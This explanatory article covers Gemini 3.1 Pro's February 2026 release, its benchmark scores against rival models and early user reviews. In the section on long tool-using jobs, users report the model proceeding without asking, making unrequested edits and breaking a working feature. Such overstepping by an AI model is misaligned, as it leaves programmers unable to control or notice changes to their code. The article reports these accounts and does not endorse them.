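# Gemini 3.1 Pro: Benchmark Scores and User Experience

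## What is Gemini 3.1 Pro, and how are AI models compared?

Gemini 3.1 Pro is a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text and other data to answer requests in words or computer code. Google released it in preview on 19 February 2026. It led many of the standard tests at the time, scoring 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a test made of abstract puzzles. But in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that "most of us" tried it briefly and had the same reaction: "It's a Gemini model."

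The benchmark scores and users' lukewarm reactions came from different uses of the model, often at different settings and through different software. This section therefore explains exactly what Google released and how people can measure its performance.

### The model and its release

Google built Gemini 3.1 Pro on Gemini 3 Pro, its leading model of November 2025. How Google improved it is largely unknown. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), is the developer's official summary of the model, its test results and its risks. For the architecture, training data and hardware, it refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Pro. *Gemini Takes the Lead*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, lists the training methods and the model's size among the details Google did not disclose.

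The model accepts text, images, audio and video, and replies in text. Its context window, the amount of material it can consider at once, is 1 million tokens. A token is usually a word or a piece of one. Anthropic, a rival developer, says a window of the same size in one of its own models can hold an entire codebase or dozens of research papers. A single reply from Gemini 3.1 Pro can be up to about 64,000 tokens long.

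Gemini 3.1 Pro reasons internally before it replies, and users of the programming interface can limit how long it does so with a setting that Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* calls the thinking level. The three levels are low, medium and high, which are relative allowances rather than fixed numbers of tokens. Google recommends low for simple instructions and chat, where speed and cost matter most, and warns that at high the model may take significantly longer to begin its answer. High is the default, and Google used it for the tests in the model card. A developer who lowers the level to save time or money is therefore using a weaker configuration than the one in the published table.

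The public could use Gemini 3.1 Pro in the Gemini app, Google's chatbot, and paying subscribers could also use it in NotebookLM, a tool for working with one's own documents. Programmers could use it through the Gemini API (application programming interface), which lets other software send requests to the model; Gemini CLI, which runs from a computer's command line; and Antigravity, Google's platform for programming with AI agents. Businesses could use it through Google's cloud services. Google charged developers the same as for Gemini 3 Pro, $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, with higher rates for prompts above 200,000 tokens. Anthropic charged $5 and $25 for its strongest model that month.

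"Preview" meant that Google did not yet consider the model finished. Google said in its release post, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, that it wanted to validate the improvements and make further advances in "ambitious agentic workflows" (long jobs that the model carries out in many steps) before making the model generally available.

Gemini 3 Deep Think, a relative of Gemini 3.1 Pro, causes a good deal of confusion because its name suggests that it runs the older Gemini 3 Pro. Google updated Deep Think on 12 February, a week before Gemini 3.1 Pro appeared, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think gets ‘major upgrade’ aimed at practical applications* (2026). Google's announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, described it as a "specialized reasoning mode" for science and engineering and gave test results well above Gemini 3 Pro's. Mowshowitz at first assumed that Google had found a better way to run the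 old model, but corrected himself once it emerged that the updated Deep Think was a way of running Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google's release post for 3.1 Pro called it the "core intelligence" behind Deep Think's results, and by the end of the month, Google's *Find out what’s new in the Gemini app in February's Gemini Drop* (2026) presented the two together as Gemini 3.1.

Deep Think is a slower and much more expensive mode of the same model, separate from the three thinking levels. *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that it cost $13.62 per task on ARC-AGI-2, about fourteen times the $0.96 for ordinary Gemini 3.1 Pro. In Google DeepMind's cybersecurity tests, Deep Think did considerably worse than the ordinary mode once the testers accounted for its running costs. Only Google AI Ultra subscribers could use it in the app, and developers had to apply for early access. Because access was so limited, Deep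 Think's scores are a poor guide to most people's experience of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### The rivals of February 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI released several models that month. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its strongest model, on 5 February, according to *Claude Opus 4.6*, a page in the research group Epoch AI's catalogue of models. On the same day, *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), by ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, announced a model aimed at programming and other long computer work. OpenAI's general-purpose model was still GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Anthropic then released the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 17 February, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Launches Claude Sonnet 4.6 as Default Model for Free and Paid* (2026). Google included it in its comparison table two days later.

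That table compares Gemini 3.1 Pro with its predecessor and these four rivals, all at a high or maximum reasoning setting. GPT-5.3-Codex has results on only two of the benchmarks. OpenAI had not yet opened that model to outside developers through its API, which would have made independent testing awkward. Newer models have since replaced all of these. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented Google DeepMind's newer model on 18 November, and the company now compares it with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol.

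### Benchmarks

Most of the numbers in a release announcement come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a leaderboard is a published ranking of models by benchmark scores or users' votes. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the basic procedure as giving the model an input, then applying grading logic to its output. The grader may be code, another AI model working from written criteria, or a human expert. Code is fast, cheap and consistent, but it can reject a good answer that takes an unexpected form. Human experts catch such cases but cost far more.

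SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, shows how a code grader works. Each task is a real problem reported in popular open-source software. The model changes the code to fix the problem, and the grader then runs the software's own tests. The model passes if the tests that used to fail now succeed and the tests that used to pass still do. The score does not measure whether a programmer would find the new code readable or want it in the project.

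The tasks come in two broad kinds. In a one-shot task, the model gives a single response, such as a translation of a letter from someone's landlord. In an agentic task, the model takes many steps with tools before anyone judges the result. To book a flight, for example, it must search the timetable, compare fares, check the airline's rules and make the reservation. Each step depends on the results of the last, so mistakes can build on one another. The grader should judge the actual outcome. Anthropic gives the same example, noting that an agent may say it has booked a flight, but the grader should check for a reservation in the airline's database.

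Even a careful grader can reject an answer that achieves the purpose of the task. Anthropic describes a test of this kind in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, used a loophole in the airline's policy to find a better solution for the customer, but the test counted it as a failure.

A model cannot open a timetable or edit a file without a harness, the software that gives it tools, instructions and memory. Gemini CLI is one such harness. When a programmer asks it to fix a bug, it shows the model the files, runs the commands the model chooses and returns the results. A score on an agentic benchmark therefore measures the model and the harness together. (Anthropic uses the term "evaluation harness" for the separate software that sets the tasks and records the grades.)

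The harness can change a model's score a lot. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the Google DeepMind table lists GPT-5.3-Codex at 64.7% in Terminus-2, the harness Google used for all the models, and at 77.3% in OpenAI's own harness, Codex. The first score is below Gemini 3.1 Pro's and the second is above it. The comparison is uneven because the table lists only a Terminus-2 result for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which might also have scored higher in a harness made for it. But OpenAI says its engineers adapted the Codex harness to GPT-5.3-Codex before launch, and people who pay for Codex benefit from that work.

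A model may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, which a single percentage doesn't show. If a model succeeds in 75% of attempts at a task, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The chance that all three succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%. Anthropic recommends the first measure where one good answer is enough, and the second where users expect the model to work every time. One good answer is enough for a mathematician looking for a proof, who can discard failed attempts, but not for someone using the model to answer customers.

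### Blind votes and Elo ratings

A second way to compare models is to ask people which answer they prefer. The best-known venue for this is Arena, a public website. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* explains that a visitor types any request and sees answers from two unnamed models. The visitor can continue the conversation with the same pair before casting a blind vote, and learns the models' names only afterwards. Arena's *FAQ* says that votes cast by people who already know the names do not count towards the rankings, which prevents brand preference from affecting them. Because visitors choose the requests and there is no answer key, the results measure what those visitors prefer on the requests they bring.

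Arena turns the votes into ratings with a statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, that is closely related to the Elo system of competitive chess. In both, only the difference between two ratings matters, and it predicts how often one side will win:

expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(difference/400))

The difference here is the opponent's rating minus the model's own. If a model is 100 points ahead, the difference is −100 and 10^(−100/400) is about 0.56, so its expected share of wins is 1/1.56, or about 64%. Equal ratings give 50%, and a 200-point lead gives 76%. A 10-point lead can decide which model ranks first on a leaderboard, but it gives a little over 51%, an advantage that a user would find very hard to notice.

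Some benchmarks also report Elo ratings. Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 led GPT-5.2 by about 144 points on one of them, GDPval-AA, which tests professional work such as financial and legal tasks. Under the Elo formula, Opus 4.6 would therefore be expected to win roughly 70% of pairings. An Elo rating only measures a competitor against others in the same pool, so Deep Think's 3455 on Codeforces, a programming competition site, cannot be compared with Opus 4.6's 1606 on GDPval-AA.

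### Reports from people's own work

The third kind of evidence is what people say after using a model for real tasks. Mowshowitz's article consists mostly of such reports, typically a few sentences long, from programmers and other frequent users. AI developers collect them more systematically. Anthropic, for example, found in early testing that 59% of the time, users of its programming tool, Claude Code, preferred Sonnet 4.6 to the older Opus 4.5. On Arena, that rate would correspond to a lead of about 63 points.

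User reports cover things that the other two methods mostly leave out. The user has picked a task that matters, knows what a good result would look like, and has to deal with the consequences when the model changes the wrong file. But the user also knows which model it is, has habits formed on its competitors, and rarely gives two models the same task. The user's verdict also reflects the harness, the price, the waiting time and whether the service was working that day. Aldo Cortesi, one of the programmers Mowshowitz quotes, had spent five hours with Gemini 3.1 Pro before giving an opinion, longer than most, and all of it in Gemini CLI. He added that he had not carefully tried the version in AI Studio, another of Google's tools for developers, and mentioned direct API access with a different coding harness as another option.

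## How well did Gemini 3.1 Pro score, and where did it trail?

Gemini 3.1 Pro led most of the tests in Google's comparison table, and on ARC-AGI-2 it more than doubled its predecessor's score. Its one very poor result was on GDPval-AA, which asks models to produce workplace documents, spreadsheets and diagrams. It scored far behind both Anthropic models in the table and well behind GPT-5.2 on that test.

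### ARC-AGI-2

An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle is a set of coloured grids. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) explains that the solver first sees some pairs of grids, typically two to five. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A grid can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. The puzzles require no language or factual knowledge, only basic ideas such as counting, symmetry and the persistence of objects.

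In one puzzle, the solver has to realise that coloured rectangles with holes in them are a key to colouring the other shapes. If a blue rectangle has two holes, for example, every other shape with two holes should be blue. Chollet and colleagues found that leading AI systems had great trouble with symbols like these, whose meaning exists only within a single puzzle.

The designers also wanted puzzles that a computer could not solve by trying huge numbers of possible rules. Entrants in a 2020 competition on the first version of the test had together solved 49% of the hidden puzzles, mostly by this kind of search. Many ARC-AGI-2 puzzles therefore combine several rules or require the solver to carry out steps in order. In one, the right place for each object depends on where the previous one went.

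To check that ordinary people could solve the puzzles, the designers tried them on 407 volunteers, who received a fee for attending plus $5 for each correct answer. At least two people solved each puzzle in the final test. About 75% of attempts succeeded, and a puzzle took 2.7 minutes on average, though *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces the next test in the series, puts the average at about five minutes. The best AI score in May 2025 was 3.0%, and Chollet and colleagues treat anything below 5% as noise.

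Nine months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1%, up from Gemini 3 Pro's 31.1%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, verified the result. Rival models Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 scored 68.8%, 58.3% and 52.9%, respectively. The foundation tests commercial models on 120 unpublished puzzles, so the lead over Opus 4.6 is about ten puzzles and the gain over Gemini 3 Pro is about 55.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more puzzles on this test than Opus 4.6 did, at a little over a quarter of the cost per puzzle. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $0.96 per puzzle, while Opus 4.6 cost $3.47 at its high reasoning setting, according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*. At that setting, Opus 4.6 scored 69.2%, slightly more than at the maximum setting in Google's table.

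This is a large improvement on a hard test, but the puzzles have little in common with most of what people ask of a chatbot. Each is small and self-contained and has one correct answer, so the solver never has to guess what a client wants or decide how long a report should be.

### The rest of Google's table

Google's model card lists 19 results for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Eighteen can be compared with a rival's result on the same test, counting Terminal-Bench 2.0 only in the harness that Google used for every model. Of those 18, Gemini 3.1 Pro led on 11, tied on 2 and trailed on 5. The table below gives nine of the results, including four of the five where it trailed. All are percentages except GDPval-AA, which is an Elo rating.

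| Benchmark | What it tests | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 77.1 | 31.1 | 68.8 (Opus 4.6) |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 94.3 | 91.9 | 92.4 (GPT-5.2) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Expert questions in many subjects | 44.4 | 37.5 | 40.0 (Opus 4.6) |
| APEX-Agents | Long tasks in banking, consulting and law | 33.5 | 18.4 | 29.8 (Opus 4.6) |
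| MCP Atlas | Multi-step work with outside tools | 69.2 | 54.1 | 61.3 (Sonnet 4.6) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with search and code | The same questions, with tools | 51.4 | 45.8 | 53.1 (Opus 4.6) |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing problems in real software | 80.6 | 76.2 | 80.8 (Opus 4.6) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | More varied programming tasks | 54.2 | 43.3 | 56.8 (GPT-5.3-Codex) |
| GDPval-AA | Professional work products | 1317 | 1195 | 1633 (Sonnet 4.6) |

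Some of these differences are tiny. The lead over GPT-5.2 on GPQA Diamond comes from about four of the test's 198 questions. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* page reports that experts with PhDs score 65% on GPQA Diamond, and skilled non-experts with web access score 34%. But the leading models all scored above 89%, so the test could no longer separate them by much.

The deficit on SWE-Bench Verified is even smaller, at 0.2 points, or one of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Epoch AI lists a somewhat larger gap on the same benchmark, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 76% and Opus 4.6 at 79%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was not weak at programming by either set of figures, and it had the best scores in Google's table on two other programming tests, LiveCodeBench Pro and SciCode. It trailed both OpenAI models on SWE-Bench Pro, where Google listed no result for either Claude model.

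On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions vetted by experts, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.4 points higher than Opus 4.6 without tools, but 1.7 points lower when the models could search the web and run code. Tools added 7.0 points to Gemini 3.1 Pro's score, 11.0 to GPT-5.2's, 13.1 to Opus 4.6's and 15.8 to Sonnet 4.6's. A model that scores higher without tools has less room to improve, but that doesn't explain the whole difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro's net gain from tools equaled about 13% of the questions it had missed without them, compared with about 22% for Opus 4.6.

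Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on some tool-use benchmarks. It led on MCP Atlas by almost eight points, and it scored 85.9% to Opus 4.6's 84.0% on BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure information on the web.

Two results not in the table above showed no progress over Gemini 3 Pro. On MMMU-Pro, which tests understanding of images together with text, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.5%, half a point below Gemini 3 Pro but above its rivals. On a test of finding details in very long material, it averaged 84.9% at lengths up to 128,000 tokens. At 1 million tokens it scored only 26.3%, the same as Gemini 3 Pro, so it does not reliably use all the material it can accept.

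### GDPval-AA

GDPval-AA uses the 220 tasks that OpenAI published from its GDPval benchmark. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, runs this version. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) bases its tasks on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, in 44 occupations and nine sectors of the US economy.

In one task, the model acts as a sound technician for a touring band and must make a stage plot, a diagram that shows each venue where the musicians stand and what equipment they use. The instructions describe five musicians with different needs. The bass player, for example, also plays the accordion and wants a microphone for talking between songs. The stage plot must be a one-page landscape PDF with icons for the equipment, a label on each microphone and monitor, and numbered lists of inputs and outputs at the top. It must be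 clear as well as accurate, because a cluttered or confusing diagram would be of little use to the venue.

Artificial Analysis runs every model in the same harness, which lets the model browse the web and run commands on a computer. An AI judge then compares the files two models produced for the same task, and the company calculates Elo ratings from many such comparisons. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that in the current version, the judge receives the task, the reference files and both submissions, labelled only A and B. It receives documents as both text and images, so it can take layout into account.

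In early 2026 the judge was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to the methodology's version history and *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article about the version of the company's tests introduced that January. The version history also shows that Gemini 3.1 Pro itself became the judge after Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro. AI judges may favour answers from their own model family, but such a bias would have helped Gemini 3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis had also tested Gemini 3 Pro for this bias, according to *GDPval-AA v2*, a reference page on systems-analysis.ru. In June 2026 the company replaced the single judge with a panel of three models from different developers.

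Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating was 1317, and Sonnet 4.6's was 1633, a difference of 316 points. The Elo formula converts this into an expected share of wins:

1 / (1 + 10^(316/400)) = 1 / (1 + 6.17) ≈ 0.14

The judge would therefore be expected to prefer Gemini 3.1 Pro's work in about 14% of pairings with Sonnet 4.6, 16% with Opus 4.6 and 30% with GPT-5.2. Against its predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Pro would win about 67%, so Google had made real progress, but from a low starting point. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026), published on the day of release, shows that GLM-5 was also ahead on this test. GLM-5, an open-weights model that anyone can download and run, is missing from Google's table.

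Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of that size. The top ratings on the current version of the test have margins of error of roughly plus or minus 20 to 30 points, and the margins in February would have had to be many times larger to account for the gap.

Effort explains part of the gap. Sonnet 4.6 used 280 million tokens at its maximum effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 4.6* (2026). It averaged nearly 1.3 million tokens per task, and its total was more than four times the previous Sonnet's. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 used about 160 million tokens and was the most expensive model tested on GDPval-AA up to that point. At a lower setting, Sonnet 4.6 might not have produced work of the same quality.

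### Why it led on APEX-Agents

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead on APEX-Agents looks odd next to its result on GDPval-AA, because both benchmarks consist of professional work. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) presents 480 long tasks written by investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. The model works in a simulated office with files and applications. When the benchmark came out in January 2026, Google's cheaper Gemini 3 Flash had the top score, 24.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the top score to 33.5% a month later.

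The tests differ in their tasks and grading. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), a study of the tools that AI agents use, notes that most APEX-Agents tasks require a written answer, such as the result of a contract review or a company valuation. Only some involve creating or editing a document. To pass a task, the model must meet every criterion on the grader's list. A single wrong figure can therefore fail an answer, even a well-presented one, but an answer with the right figures can pass despite poor presentation.

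GDPval-AA has no pass mark. The judge chooses between two finished products, so if both are correct, the better organised or more complete one is likely to win. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a technical report on another AI system, draws a similar distinction between GDPval, which emphasises the quality of the finished work, and APEX-Agents, which emphasises sustained work across many files under strict criteria. The two results suggest that Gemini 3.1 Pro was good at finding the right answer in a pile of documents but much worse at turning it into something a colleague would want to receive. The scores alone can't prove this, since the benchmarks also use different tasks and harnesses.

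Google's release-day table showed the 316-point deficit a few rows below the ARC-AGI-2 score. Readers could therefore see that Gemini 3.1 Pro might disappoint at office work without waiting for users' complaints.

### Composite scores and cost

Gemini 3.1 Pro led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, then a weighted average of ten tests, with 57 points. Opus 4.6 had 53, GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.6 each had 51, and GLM-5 had 50. Artificial Analysis ran the tests itself, with early access from Google.

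Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on six of the ten tests. Its clearest win was on CritPt, a set of unpublished research-level physics problems. It solved 18% of them, more than five percentage points ahead of the next-best model. It also led on AA-Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge and penalises wrong guesses, largely because it guessed less often than Gemini 3 Pro.

Running the full index cost $892 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with $2,486 for Opus 4.6 and $2,304 for GPT-5.2. Among these models, only GLM-5 cost less, at $547. Google charged less per token than Anthropic, and Gemini used fewer tokens than either Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 did at its top setting. For a company that sends millions of requests, saving more than 60% could easily matter more than a four-point difference in the index.

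Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall index score hides its poor result on GDPval-AA. Artificial Analysis converts GDPval-AA ratings to percentages before adding them to the index, and *Gemini Takes the Lead* gives these as 40% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 57% for Sonnet 4.6. Gemini would lose six out of seven comparisons with Sonnet 4.6, but after the conversion it was only 17 points behind on one of ten tests, and its leads in science and programming more than made up for that. GDPval-AA alone would have been a better guide for someone who mainly wanted slides and spreadsheets, since Sonnet 4.6 came first there despite being six points lower in the index.

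On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which puts models on a common scale using results from many benchmarks, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156. Opus 4.6 also scored 156, Gemini 3 Pro scored 153, and an OpenAI model from December 2025 scored 157. The other summary of Gemini 3.1 Pro's abilities, which used different tests and combined them differently, ranked it as the best model available.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 tied, but they had very different strengths, so people using them for different tasks could reasonably disagree about which was better. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74% on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual knowledge, while Opus 4.6 scored 47%. It also solved 51% of a set of chess puzzles, compared with 21% for Opus 4.6. But on MirrorCode, a software engineering benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 9% and Opus 4.6 scored 33%.

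### Against the models of late 2026

Gemini 3.1 Pro soon lost its lead. An issue of Mikhail Doroshenko's newsletter of benchmark results listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 85.0% on ARC-AGI-2. The same issue listed Claude Opus 4.7 at 57.3 on the Intelligence Index, level with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and at 1753 on GDPval-AA, more than 400 points above Gemini's score.

When Gemini 3.1 Pro was released, it ranked second of the 162 models on Epoch AI's index. It now ranks joint 42nd of 248, and the best score on the index has risen from about 157 to 173. The gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the best score varies widely by test. The best score on GPQA Diamond is now 97%, less than three points above the figure Google reported for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February, and the best on SWE-Bench Verified is 83%. Both tests had little room left for improvement. On MirrorCode, the best score is now 98%, compared with 9% for Gemini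 3.1 Pro.

Artificial Analysis has changed its index several times since February, so old and new scores are not comparable. Its *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) gave Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 a score of 57 in July, the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro's score in February, but on a version with harder tests. The company has since dropped GPQA Diamond, the original Humanity's Last Exam and GDPval-AA from the index. Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* profile, which it updates as the index changes, now gives the model a score of 30, down from 57 because the tests became harder. The median for comparable models is 28.

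GDPval-AA continues as a separate test with a new rating scale. Claude Opus 5.5 leads at 1866, and Google's top model, Gemini 4 Carbon, is 14th at 1733. In a customer testimonial on the Google DeepMind website, the document-management company Box reported that the newer Gemini 4 Argon was 14% more accurate than 3.1 Pro at work with documents in Box's own tests.

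## What did users and reviewers say about it?

Many people who wrote about Gemini 3.1 Pro in its first weeks called it extremely clever but said they did their main work with something else. They liked its answers to single hard questions and the pictures it drew in code. They complained mostly about how it handled long jobs with files and tools. Google was also short of server capacity for weeks, and some users were angry that they could hardly reach the model.

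### Mowshowitz's review

Mowshowitz published his review no earlier than 3 March 2026, twelve days after the launch, since it mentions Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model released that day according to the writer Robin Sloan's *Maybe the G in AGI stands for Gemini* (2026). Mowshowitz himself thought 3.1 Pro looked modestly better than Claude Opus 4.6 on the benchmarks. He called his article "highly skippable" and ended by suggesting that people might occasionally use the model. He almost never used Gemini, and said he would not have Google's top subscription if he didn't write about AI full time.

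The rest of his evidence on everyday use comes from 18 other people, whose posts he sorted loosely into positive and negative feedback. Some of the sharpest criticism is under the positive heading, often because the writer began by praising the model's intelligence. Much of the negative section comes from people who had noticed nothing new or had barely tried the model. Piotr Zaborszczyk saw no real change from Gemini 3 Pro, though he wondered whether his questions had been hard enough. A user called Dusto, who already had Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex for daily work and had been disappointed by Gemini before, put 3.1 Pro last in the queue. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, cancelled his subscription to Google AI Ultra.

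### Drawings, hard problems and price

SVG graphics drew the most praise. An SVG file describes a picture as code, with coordinates for its lines and curves, so the model has to plan where every shape goes. Junior García called the model "insanely good" at animating SVGs. Dominik Lukes recommended it for complex arrangements of abstract shapes if the user was willing to wait six minutes. Simon Willison, a programmer who tests new models on his blog, asked for a pelican riding a bicycle. After 323.9 seconds of reasoning, the model produced a pelican in a baseball cap, with its legs on the correct sides of the frame and a fish in the basket.

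SVG Arena, a leaderboard for this kind of drawing, offers some support for this beyond individual pictures. Louie Peters reported in *TAI #193* (2026) that Gemini 3.1 Pro led Opus 4.6 there by 95 points. Under the Elo formula, Gemini would win about 63% of pairings between the two. Peters runs Towards AI, a company that trains AI engineers, and his staff use all three leading developers' models every day.

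Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly improved on its predecessor in a test by Eric Hal Schwartz, in TechRadar's *Gemini 3.1 Pro vs Gemini 3 Pro*. He asked both models for an SVG of a solar system with three planets orbiting at different speeds. Gemini 3 Pro made a still picture with arrows to suggest movement, whereas 3.1 Pro wrote code that made the planets circle the sun. But Chong-U, one of the people in Mowshowitz's collection, found a solar system simulation underwhelming.

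Several programmers each described a difficult problem that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved after a rival model had struggled with it. In a launch-day discussion on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, a user called sheepscreek reported that Gemini had fixed a race condition in one attempt, after Claude Opus 4.6 had struggled with it across three. A race condition is a bug that appears only when two parts of a program happen to act in the wrong order, which makes it hard to find. Even so, sheepscreek planned to use Gemini for general knowledge and research, and Claude to finish the work.

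The most detailed praise for its mathematics came from a reader of Mowshowitz's review who tests new models on three problems at about postgraduate level. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 were the first models to solve the easiest one, and Gemini's solution was simpler and easier to read. Gemini solved the second easily, with a more general proof than the reader's own, while Opus needed strong hints and still left some inaccuracies. Neither solved the third unaided, but Gemini found the first important idea and reached a correct solution after heavy hinting, while Opus made no progress. The reader also found Gemini's mistakes easier to locate, because it used elementary steps where Opus tended to appeal to advanced theorems.

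A user called Medo42 found Gemini 3.1 Pro as good as Gemini 3 Pro at reading handwriting, and better than any earlier model at copying out a Scrabble board from a picture, with only two tiles misplaced. In Medo42's coding test, the model made one error, which it corrected when given a second chance. Ben Schulz said it quickly found bugs in his data-processing code, but he thought its knowledge of string theory and quantum field theory was weaker than Claude's and ChatGPT's.

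Schulz's view of its physics seems at odds with its first place on CritPt, the set of research-level physics problems. This may be because he used the Gemini app. Peters ran the same prompts in the app and in AI Studio and got noticeably better results from AI Studio, even compared with the app's most expensive subscription. The tasks also differ, and a model can solve a well-defined problem but still be unreliable about the finer points of a theory.

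Price was the other attraction. On Hacker News, a user called sdeiley complained that people treated Gemini as "dead weight" although it cost half as much as Opus. One programmer replied that they would not accept a model 80% as good for half the price, because even the expensive one cost so little compared with the value of the work. Another said that saving half the price was worthless if the model took up more of the programmer's time. A third said that the importance of the saving depends on how many requests a customer sends.

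### Long jobs with tools

Google promised "exceptional instruction following" on the model's product page and "precise tool usage and reliable multi-step execution" in its developer documentation. Users reported the most trouble in these areas.

Aldo Cortesi spent five hours with the model in Gemini CLI, the longest trial that anyone in Mowshowitz's collection mentioned. He found that Gemini had become better at calling tools and following instructions, but called both "not great". He judged it "strictly worse" than either Claude or Codex at planning and carrying out work. He tested it in Google's own software because all the leading companies price their models in a way that steers programmers towards subscriptions, so he thought it natural to judge what a subscriber gets.

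A user called typebulb had a more mixed experience. Gemini 3.1 Pro quickly solved a problem that had given Opus 4.6 trouble, but then handled code diffs badly. A diff lists the lines to remove from a file and the lines to replace them with. If the model misquotes an existing line or puts the change in the wrong place, the edit can fail or damage working code, even if the idea is right. The model also ignored instructions and made bad assumptions about the context. Typebulb compared it to "a genius who struggles with office work," which also fits its results on GDPval-AA.

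Other users thought it acted too soon. Schulz said it would start coding when it should have asked for context, as Gemini 3 Pro had done. Lukes called it "too wilful and headlong" to be his main tool for long jobs. He happily used the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash on many small projects, but he hesitated to let a Gemini model work on a large codebase in case it made changes without his knowledge. In a large project, a programmer may not notice an unrequested edit until something breaks.

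The Hacker News discussion has many similar complaints, some from former Google employees. One former employee, spankalee, called Gemini "stunningly good" at reasoning and writing raw code, but said it got stuck in loops and edited files in odd ways even when it had proper editing tools. These complaints are limited evidence about 3.1 Pro because the discussion was only hours old, and spankalee was describing Gemini 3 Pro and hoping that 3.1 would be better. The older model would stop to ask clarifying questions in Gemini CLI but not in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, so its tendency to proceed without asking depended partly on the harness.

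Programmers in Antigravity could switch between Gemini and Claude without changing harness, which makes their comparisons more informative. *Why Claude Opus 4.6 works way better than Gemini 3.1 Pro High?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, describes switching to Gemini after the Opus quota ran out. Gemini needed several rounds to do what Opus did in one, and it broke a working feature while the user was writing the complaint. Another user found that Gemini kept going back and forth over which tools to use, and preferred the smaller Gemini Flash for simple jobs. A third said Gemini was unlucky to be listed next to Opus in the menu, but thought it was "actually pretty good in a lot of cases" and used it for tiny bug fixes.

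The comparison isn't completely fair even within the same software, because someone who switches after reaching their Opus limit may be asking Gemini to take over a half-finished job and code that another model wrote. Some people in the thread suspected that Google had weakened the model since launch, but their only evidence was their own impressions.

Google also released a second version of the model, with "customtools" at the end of its name, which Peters described as optimised for autonomous agents. Willison noted that it might use tools better than the standard version in some situations. Developers who connected custom tools to the standard version may therefore have seen worse behaviour than they would have with Google's recommended set-up.

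Petr Baudis wanted to use Gemini 3.1 Pro in production, inside software that other people depend on. He thought it might be "super smart" at answering a single question in a chat. But it also used stale, formulaic language, returned empty responses, sometimes produced about 10,000 tokens of the word "Done." and occasionally broke into what he called "existential dread". At Google's prices, 10,000 output tokens cost only 12 cents. The bigger problem is that the software needs extra code to detect a useless answer and try again, since no person is there to notice it. Baudis was disappointed because he considered the model the most intelligent available, and it was cheaper than Claude Sonnet. He blamed the way Google graded answers in the later stages of training, but gave no evidence.

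Sloan also used Gemini models inside larger programs, and they were his favourites. He liked their speed, price and versatility, particularly with images, and thought Anthropic and OpenAI were tuning their models too narrowly for coding. He was writing about the Gemini family on the day Flash-Lite came out, so his praise is not specifically for 3.1 Pro. Still, his experience suggests that Gemini could work well inside other software, at least for interpreting a picture and returning a result.

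One of the most damaging reports came from a programmer who had used Gemini every day since late 2025. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro + Antigravity*, posted on Google's forum in March, the programmer accepted that the benchmark gains were real but said they had not helped. The model took about 35 seconds to begin an answer, compared with about three for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Over a session of 40 to 50 exchanges, that would add 21 to 27 minutes of waiting. The model also made a basic mistake in T-SQL, a database language, by putting other code after the command GO, which must be on its own line. The programmer had never seen 2.5 Pro make this error. By the time of the post, the programmer was using Gemini for only about 20% of their coding work and Claude for most of the rest.

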